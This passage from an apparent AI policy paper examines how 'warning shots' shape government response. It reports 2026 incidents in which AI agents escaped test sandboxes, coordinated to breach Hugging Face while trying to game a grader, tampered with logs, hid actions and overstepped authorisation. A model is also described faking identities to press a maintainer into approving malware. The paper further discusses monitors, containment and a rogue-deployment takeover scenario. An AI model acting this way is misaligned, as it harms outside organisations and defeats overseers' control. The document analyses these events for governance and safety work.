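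The paper grades several imagined AI events as pass, uncertain or fail on the first seven criteria. It omits the eighth because that one depends mostly on how well advocates have prepared. It concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments should act without waiting for one.

Several of the criteria agree with earlier research. Birkland also expects sudden and surprising events to get more attention, and having a proposal ready corresponds to Kingdon's policy stream. Experiments also support the suddenness criterion. People reset their idea of what is normal every few years, and they find climate change more urgent when they see whether a lake froze each winter than when they see a temperature curve.

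Unlike the others, the seventh criterion depends on what someone wants. The writers want to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, so they count it as a failure if an event leads governments to spend money on better defences. This makes sense given their goal, because defences against today's hackers might not work against a superintelligence, and using AI for defence gives governments another reason to develop it.

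Past accidents give little reason to expect backlash of this kind. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl required governments to warn and help each other, but not to close reactors. The Montreal Protocol did phase out a whole class of chemicals, but industry could switch to substitutes, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. Three Mile Island seems to have reinforced a decline in nuclear power that was already under way. The United States approved no new commercial reactors after the accident until 2012, but Birkland cites research showing that American nuclear power was already in steep decline by 1974.

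The same response can look like a success or a failure depending on what people hoped for. The American response to Three Mile Island shows how far apart the verdicts can be:

| What someone wanted | Verdict on the response |
|---|---|
| A halt to the technology | Partial success: new reactor approvals stopped for decades, but existing plants kept running |
| Regulation | Success: the regulator reformed training and emergency planning |
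| Better defences | Success: operators inspected each other's plants and shared safety data |
| No overreaction | Arguably a failure: an accident with no immediate deaths raised costs for years |

An accident can lead to regulation of AI without meeting the backlash criterion, since people can welcome a technology and still want rules for it. But attribution has to be more accurate than it does for a halt, which a mistaken belief that AI caused a disaster could still help to bring about. A regulator needs to know whether the developer, the company that used the model or somebody else was at fault. Having a response available also matters more, because legislators need a detailed text to regulate, while a demand for a halt can fit in a sentence.

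The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for better defences in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity or the internet, and recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no useful class of past events to count and no precise model. They therefore prefer policies that help even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

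Narayanan and Kapoor divide such policies into four groups. The first protects institutions such as the free press, and the second builds technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They think these three groups would help however AI develops. The fourth promotes competition and openly available models, and they accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. People who want a halt could therefore support the first three groups, and the main disagreement is over the fourth.

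On this view, a warning shot can succeed without meeting most of the eight criteria. People don't have to turn against AI, or even attribute the event to it. If a hospital fixes its software after an attack, it is safer from the next attacker, whether or not that attacker uses AI. Restrictions on who can have powerful models would be a worse outcome on this view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate the market and leave society exposed when a model leaks.

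But disasters do not automatically lead to resilience either. The study of 85 countries measured resilience policies and found that worse disasters were not followed by more of them. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or improve the air in buildings.

In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American federal government finds difficult. A president can restrict AI companies with far less help. Restrictions may therefore be the easiest response to carry out after a frightening incident, although they are the response Narayanan and Kapoor like least.

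One essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable abilities do justify exceptional measures. A warning shot would weaken the first objection by demonstrating a harm that had only been anticipated. It would not weaken the other two, and it could strengthen them if officials used the emergency to avoid a vote.

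People who mainly fear overreaction have reason to want a slower response. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. People who want to halt frontier AI could see the same kind of delay as the policy window closing.

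## AI agents that break out of their tests

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a computer by itself, such as running code or filling in web forms. Developers test agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep those actions from affecting the outside world. During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped such tests several times and reached other organisations' systems. There is already a record of the dates, investigations and official responses for this kind of event, but it covers only what somebody noticed and published.

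### The breach of Hugging Face

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, two months before the breach. That day, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service for installing software, although the agents were supposed to work separately. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the faults they had found, rebuilt the service and restarted tests of the models' hacking ability. By 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild, agents were online and exchanging messages again.

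In the hacking test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained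 some private data. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure its full hacking ability.

The first public explanation of the motive was incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could generate the right answers within hours of setting up the board. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated grader would also check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. This correction came five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, which is another reason to doubt that an event's meaning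 is settled in the first three days.

Some agents declined to take part, and a few wrote that the attack was unethical. Another agent stopped because it wasn't authorised to touch outside systems, but continued when a different agent posted "GO". The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. These cases were small, but better disguises would have been harder to find.

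OpenAI and the state of California give different accounts of how the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the state alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face noticed first on either account, and KQED reported that it detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests.

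### Other incidents, and how long they stayed hidden

Similar breaches had happened before this one, which Hugging Face's chief executive called "possibly the first of its kind". On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the portal held aggregate data on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. California's complaint, by contrast, refers to foreign government databases that store "sensitive health information".

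In another case, Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

In a more worrying test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic's review found that the model was hard to redirect and that telling it real people were involved did not stop it.

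AISI has also measured the share of test runs in which a model attacks software outside its assigned target, and such rates are rare in this field. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, did this in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Rates from a simulation cannot simply be applied to ordinary use, but they allow models to be compared in a way that a list of incidents does not.

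| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| Agent in OpenAI training reaches the internet | 26 May | 5 August | 71 days |
| Agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | 28 September | 123 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
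| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 and 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| Mythos 5 targets a software maintainer | Summer | 23 October | About 2 to 5 months |

The Hugging Face breach has by far the shortest delay, probably because its victim was a technology company that caught the attack in progress. Nobody has confirmed whose agents were involved in the Canadian case. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found the attempts and thought they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company.

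The number of incidents depends on what counts as an incident. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating must include many that are much smaller.

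### Severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a way to sort such cases. They place loss-of-control events on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
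- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** a permanent event of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

All the incidents in the table are deviations. The false police tip is near zero in both severity and persistence. The Medicare case also seems low in both, but its persistence is hard to judge because nobody noticed the agent for months, and persistence measures how hard something is to stop once people try. The Mythos 5 case is low in severity but higher in persistence, because the model kept going after its developer tried to redirect it.

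The Hugging Face breach ranks highest overall. Its severity was modest, but the problem recurred: OpenAI cleared the first message board and closed the routes it knew about, yet the same thing had happened again by the time the service was running. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, described this as agents taking control of "a large part of OpenAI", which is broader than OpenAI's description of a single cluster. In either case, the company was able to shut the runs down and did so.

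Stix and colleagues warn that their boundaries are not exact, and other definitions would sort the incidents differently. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which covers every case here. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, requires "no clear path to regaining control", a condition none of them meets. "Loss of control" in 2027 could therefore be almost certain or very unlikely, depending on the definition a forecasting question uses.

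### Who saw it coming

The harm forecasts from LEAP, Metaculus and Manifold are little help in judging who expected the breach, because their questions required deaths or large financial losses. Manifold's loss-of-control market, which stood at 25% in May 2026, came closest to covering the breach, but it required more than $100 million in damage. The breach fits the market's description of a system that evades human oversight, but OpenAI's summary of the incident gives no damage figure, and nothing in it suggests a loss of that size. A better question would have been whether a developer would confirm, before a given date, that its agents had entered another organisation's systems during a test, since this has no damage threshold and is easy to resolve.

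Some people anticipated this kind of event without giving it a probability. In late 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that the threat of loss of control would grow significantly within a couple of years. They advised developers to consider every action a tool could enable before giving it to an agent. That was good advice for this case, where a service for installing software could also carry messages. But they deliberately gave no probabilities, so their forecast can't be scored. Hugging Face's first statement, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. That forecast was right about how such an attack would run but didn't specify its source, which in this case was a leading developer's own test.

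An older argument, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, looks half right. It warned that many similar systems with a shared flaw might coordinate, and hundreds of agents running the same model did coordinate. It also inferred that there would be no early failure to learn from, but there was one. Gwern expected early failures to look silly, which fits the police tip much better than the breach.

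Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, already knew about the breach but still got most of it wrong. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five mistaken assumptions she had made. She had expected a handful of agents to escape separately and steal answer keys, not hundreds of agents to form teams, risk failing their own tasks to help others, or tamper with their own logs.

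In late August, Cotra forecast that frontier agents would probably be *capable*, within six months, of setting up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of themselves that keep running covertly inside an AI company. The forecast covered only the first of several steps, and in later ones the agents would compromise the company's monitoring, bring newer models into the group and gradually gain control of AI development. Some readers misread it as a prediction that AI would take over within six months.

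The forecast expires around the end of February 2027, but it will be hard to score because, if nobody finds a rogue deployment by then, agents may have lacked the ability, chosen not to use it, or used it without being detected. Cotra also feels that the breach was more than 50% of the way to a full takeover, but there is no agreed way to measure this. One commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the systems were trying very hard to finish a task and found deception useful. If so, the agents were less like conspirators, but a more capable group of them wouldn't be much safer.

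Her claim that this might be the last clear warning repeats the old concealment argument, now with some evidence. The agents were researching ways to alter their records, though they were trying to fool the grader and made little effort to hide from people. But OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for these tests, so this one conspicuous failure doesn't show how well agents would hide from decent supervision.

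### What the incidents changed

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, which settled attribution unusually quickly. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for models it planned to deploy, and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI attributes the wider tightening of safeguards both to the breach and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so some of it would probably have happened without the breach.

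The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its incident report.

The July breach also led indirectly to a second pause, since without it OpenAI might not have looked so hard at its agents' behaviour or reacted so strongly to what it found. While reviewing that behaviour, OpenAI found that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It disclosed this on 25 September and announced the next day that it was pausing training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns about that model's unauthorised behaviour.

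The link to government action is weaker. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down. Legislators rarely write a bill in two days, so the proposal probably existed already, which would fit Kingdon's view that proposals often wait for a problem to be attached to. The June export-control directive came before the breach, so it can't be a response to it. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission's probe of AI companies had also begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, though the incidents gave the commission more to ask about.

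Several other responses followed the incidents but had more than one cause. AI company staff signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for control over the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that developers coordinate, and that countries cooperate. His concerns included AI systems that help to build their successors, which would have worried him even if no breach had occurred. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios and Reuters reported. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as self-policing. The timing suggests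 that the incidents contributed to these responses, but trade talks and rapid AI progress also gave governments and companies reasons to act.

California's lawsuit has the clearest connection to the Hugging Face hack. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

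The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is about what METR's investigators estimate they used in free computing credits from OpenAI. A court could count violations very differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and those demands could cost the company far more.

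Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI. In his account, OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and the result was foreseeable. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted by Straight Arrow, similarly thought that the "rogue" framing moved blame from the company to the model. These critics accept that AI carried out the attack, but they attribute it to corporate negligence rather than treating it as a first sign of uncontrollable systems, as others do. Their reading supports liability and ordinary security law more than a halt, since a more careful company could presumably have carried on.

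Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial frontier models refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Nvidia and dozens of other companies then formed an alliance to build open defensive tools, days after many of them had urged the government not to ban open models. But safety advocates worried that open models would reach the same hacking ability within months and that anyone could strip out their safeguards.

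The response included two training pauses, a delayed flagship model and a lawsuit by California, where OpenAI is based. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which argued in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications, now looks too pessimistic. By October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* described a regulatory "whirlwind". But the largest changes were OpenAI's own decisions, which it can reverse. Governments mostly sent letters, opened inquiries and signed voluntary agreements, and by mid-November no court had ruled on California's claims. People who wanted better defences or more investigation got a fair amount of what they sought, but there was very little progress towards binding limits on frontier development, which others wanted.

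### Where preparation could help

How much a *disclosure deadline* would shorten delays of three months depends on what starts the clock. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took eight days to detect the intrusion and two more to disclose its role, so a rule requiring disclosure within 72 hours of detection would have changed nothing. If the clock had started in late May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission, regulators could have known six weeks before the attack. A deadline for reporting near misses would therefore help more than a shorter deadline for reporting disasters, although companies with thousands of small incidents would need to report most of them in bulk.

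Existing laws cover some of these incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the European law but that future incidents may not be. Legislators who want to fix such gaps could draft an amendment now, using the breach as a test case.

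The METR investigation shows both the value and the limits of outside investigators. They corrected the public account of the motive and found the log tampering on their second-to-last day at OpenAI. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators say their report notes every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that, while editing, they considered whether harsh findings would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted such investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American crash investigators, by law if necessary.

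State officials have had even less access. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Limited access can make officials' descriptions less accurate. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* referred to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", but the company says it never intended to release it.

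Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If the evaluators see only models intended for release, they would miss a prototype like the one that led the attack. It would be more useful for them to monitor any model above a certain capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

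Containment standards for tests would have to account for the fact that testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, which is also when an escape would do the most harm. OpenAI later found that its public product's instructions and software setup could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but testing under those conditions may hide the ability that testers want to measure. Monitoring avoids much of this problem because it can run without changing the model's instructions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the company improved its monitors' detection of this type of behaviour after seeing what had happened.

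OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed to install software, and the service that supplied it was connected. A standard could require a fixed copy of the software with no live connection, separate services for separate agents, and a way for agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. These measures wouldn't guarantee containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Mythos 5 case suggests that government testers, as well as companies, need such standards.

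The events of early July are the best argument for setting *conditions for resuming* tests and training. OpenAI stopped, fixed the problems it understood and restarted before it knew why the agents had been communicating. A written rule against restarting until someone had explained the cause could have prevented the breach. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

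This is a *tripwire*, an observation agreed in advance to trigger a specified action. The condition for ending the September pause was vaguer. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the company to decide whether it has met the condition. A firmer condition might be that an outside team tries for a month to get an agent out of the rebuilt sandbox and fails. People who want a halt would prefer a test that no current company could pass. Those who fear overreaction could accept such a rule if it also stated in advance what would be enough to start again.

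## AI-enabled cyberattacks on essential services

In this scenario, people use AI to disrupt a service that the public depends on, such as power, water, fuel, hospitals or payments. The attackers might be criminals seeking a ransom or a government at war, and the AI might write one short script or run most of the operation. The attack is intentional, unlike the Hugging Face breach, in which agents acted without human instruction. LEAP's forecasters consider cyberattacks among the most likely sources of a harm event, but the more specific forecasts mostly measure something other than disrupted services.

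### Forecasts of losses and blackouts

LEAP's ninth wave asked how much money people will report losing to cyber-enabled crime. The losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these median expert forecasts:

| AI progress by 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
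| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

If progress is rapid, the experts also see a 25% chance that losses reach $93 billion or more by 2031.

Rapid progress raises the 2031 forecast by 52%, but both forecasts are below a simple trend. Losses roughly doubled in the three years to 2025, and two more periods of the same growth would give

$21 billion × (21 ÷ 10.3)² ≈ $87 billion

So the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI can match the best humans by 2030. That forecast could be right if banks get better at stopping fraud. It could also be too cautious, like those of the AI Digest's forecasters, who underestimated scores on the hacking test Cybench.

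These figures are a poor guide to outages, because cybercrime losses could set a record every year without anyone losing water or power. Many respondents expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the losses. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack caused fuel shortages across the southeastern United States, but the ransom was $4.4 million, or about 0.02% of the losses reported for 2025.

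In autumn 2025, 45 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack targeting AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. The question apparently excludes blackouts caused by hackers who use AI to break into an ordinary power company.

Two separate forecasting questions would be more useful than one combined question. The first is whether a cyberattack will cut off an essential service to at least 100,000 people for a day. The second is whether, if such an attack happens, a government or an AI developer will confirm within six months that AI played a material part. With a combined question, readers can't tell whether forecasters doubt that the attack will happen or that AI's role will be confirmed.

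### Why capability does not give the frequency of attacks

Models are quickly getting better at hacking. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assigned target more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate reflects a model's inclination to stray as well as its skill. The institute tested Astra without its cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same behaviour from the released product.

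To get from such results to a number of attacks, a forecaster needs several other quantities:

disruptive attacks a year = groups × attempts per group × chance of getting in × chance that getting in causes disruption

As an invented example, suppose that four groups each make 25 break-in attempts a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that 10% of those disrupt a service. That gives one disruptive attack a year. If better AI doubles the chance of getting in, the rate becomes two. If utilities then disconnect three-quarters of their exposed equipment, the rate might fall to 0.5, and if a war then triples the number of groups, it rises to 1.5. This illustrates how a change in motive or exposure can outweigh a large change in capability.

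AI can also increase the number of groups able to attack essential services. In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against the industrial controllers that run pumps, valves and other machinery (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). They said AI greatly reduces the expertise and time attackers need, and they thought these attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. This is good evidence of intent and growing ability, but it doesn't show when disruptive attacks will happen or how often.

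The recent surge in attacks seems to be due more to war than to any new AI model. Technology analysts say that Iran-backed attacks on the United States rose sharply after the US and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026 (Combs, 2026). A profit motive, by contrast, can discourage attacks on essential services, because a criminal who shuts down a fuel supply may get a ransom but also attracts far more attention from the authorities than one who defrauds pensioners.

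### What the public felt

Past attacks differ greatly in how much ordinary people noticed them:

| Attack | What the public felt | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | About 230,000 people lost power for a few hours | None: it came before capable AI agents |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | A brief outage near Kyiv | None, for the same reason |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages, queues and panic buying | None, for the same reason |
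| Espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 | Almost nothing | An AI agent did most of the work |
| Nine Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Stolen records, but no reported loss of essential services | Clear evidence of AI coding agents |
| Minnesota water utilities, July 2026 | One treatment plant offline for a few hours | Not established |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Spoiled food and fires | Not established |

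People felt the technically easier attack on Colonial more than the harder ones on Ukraine's grid. The hackers in Ukraine reached the grid itself and in 2016 apparently intended much more prolonged damage, but the outages made little lasting impression outside the security community. At Colonial, the criminals compromised billing systems and never touched the pipeline's controls, but millions of drivers noticed when the company itself stopped the flow of fuel.

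None of the seven attacks both caused a disruption that people felt and is known to have involved AI. The espionage campaign gave the public little to react to, and officials have not confirmed that AI played a role in the attacks on water and refrigeration. Only an attack with both features could work as a warning shot.

The Colonial attack also shows that an agency can make rules quickly when it already has the power to do so. About three weeks after the shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. Congress took ten months to pass a broader reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), the law's detailed regulations were still pending more than four years after it passed,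 with completion expected in September 2026. Both measures put duties on the companies that attackers might hit, and regulation after an AI-enabled attack would most likely do the same.

### Did AI help the attackers in Minnesota?

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Braham's plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. In Plymouth, workers ran equipment by hand after communications failed at two water towers and several wastewater stations (The Hacker News, *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). By 28 July, the state knew of no active requests for residents to change their drinking habits (ABC News, *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say*, 2026).

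The wider campaign was more serious, with attackers targeting more than 100 exposed water-system controllers in July, according to figures from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Some utilities told customers to boil their water. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, including flooding and lost water pressure, according to Mondaq.

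Investigators have not publicly confirmed that AI played any part in the Minnesota attack. The August advisory by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA is the closest official evidence, but it names no attacker and doesn't mention Minnesota. When asked about the FBI's approach after the water attacks, a senior FBI cyber official said that criminals' use of AI was "happening now". Combs reports that the FBI later clarified he was not directly referring to those attacks.

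There is more evidence about CyberAv3ngers, a suspected group that researchers link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was one of two groups that claimed the Minnesota attack in August, though officials had not confirmed either claim. The security company Recorded Future watched the group for about nine months and found signs that it was moving towards organised use of AI, including several models at once. General use of AI wouldn't show that the group used it in a particular attack. HeadTopics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی*, which relays an Axios report from December, says that researchers had not determined whether AI contributed to recent attacks in Europe.

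CyberAv3ngers may not have needed AI to break into industrial controllers. The security group Unit 42 found that the hackers had spent 18 months building tools to tamper with the controllers. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes that they got in because utilities had left the controllers reachable from the internet. AI could have sped up the preparation, but the exposed equipment seems to have been the bigger problem.

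### Attribution, surprise and response

This scenario rates as mixed on *attribution*. Attackers will almost certainly use AI somewhere in the next major attack on infrastructure, since it is useful and easy to get. Investigators are therefore likely to find that attackers used AI, but use alone is weak evidence that AI materially caused the attack, as it would be for a search engine. To show that it did, they would need evidence that without AI the attack would have failed, come much later or done less damage.

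In the Mexican breach, code changed so fast that AI's involvement was fairly clear, and in the espionage campaign, Anthropic could identify its own model's work. Other attacks may be harder to attribute to AI, because ordinary scripts also run at machine speed and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer.

People can also suspect an attack when there was none. In November 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, outages affected American banks, government networks and air travel. The director of national intelligence told Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused them, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* (2026). People worried about overreaction to AI need investigators who can rule out an attack this quickly.

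The grade for *surprise* is poor because governments have warned about attacks on infrastructure for years. CISA updated its warning about Iranian attacks on industrial controllers four days before the Minnesota incident. A series of small attacks could also get people used to them. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin still described Iranian attacks as historically "localized" with minimal damage, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). An attack would probably surprise officials only if it did much more harm than earlier ones, or if AI let a few amateurs do what only a state could do before.

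Some people who want to halt frontier AI expect the public to respond to an attack by blaming the attacker rather than AI development, and governments to respond by spending money on AI defences. Recent cases strongly support the first expectation. In October, attackers raised temperatures in refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French sites, in some cases from −27°C to more than 50°C. Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές* reports at least 15 fires. On 9 November, France formally blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, issued arrest warrants for three people and sought European sanctions. Iran denied the accusation. *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US Treasury had also sanctioned Iranian hackers in August over other breaches of critical infrastructure.

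The prediction about money is less accurate so far. After the water attacks, support grew for minimum security standards, more funding and better intelligence sharing, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026). Federal agencies told utilities to disconnect controllers from the internet and change default passwords. None of these defences is particularly related to AI. However, the attacks are an imperfect test of the prediction because nobody had established that AI was involved.

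When AI's role in an attack was clear, AI companies recommended using more AI. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made its model crucial for defence. Nvidia and its partners made a similar argument after the Hugging Face breach. These companies had a commercial interest in recommending AI, so their reactions are weak evidence of what legislators would do.

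### The case for blaming attackers and paying for defence

This would arguably be the right response. Someone chose to attack a water supply, and a state that orders such an attack is responsible for it whatever tools its hackers used. Disconnecting an exposed controller also protects it from attackers who don't use AI. Limits on future frontier models would not affect capable models that people have already downloaded.

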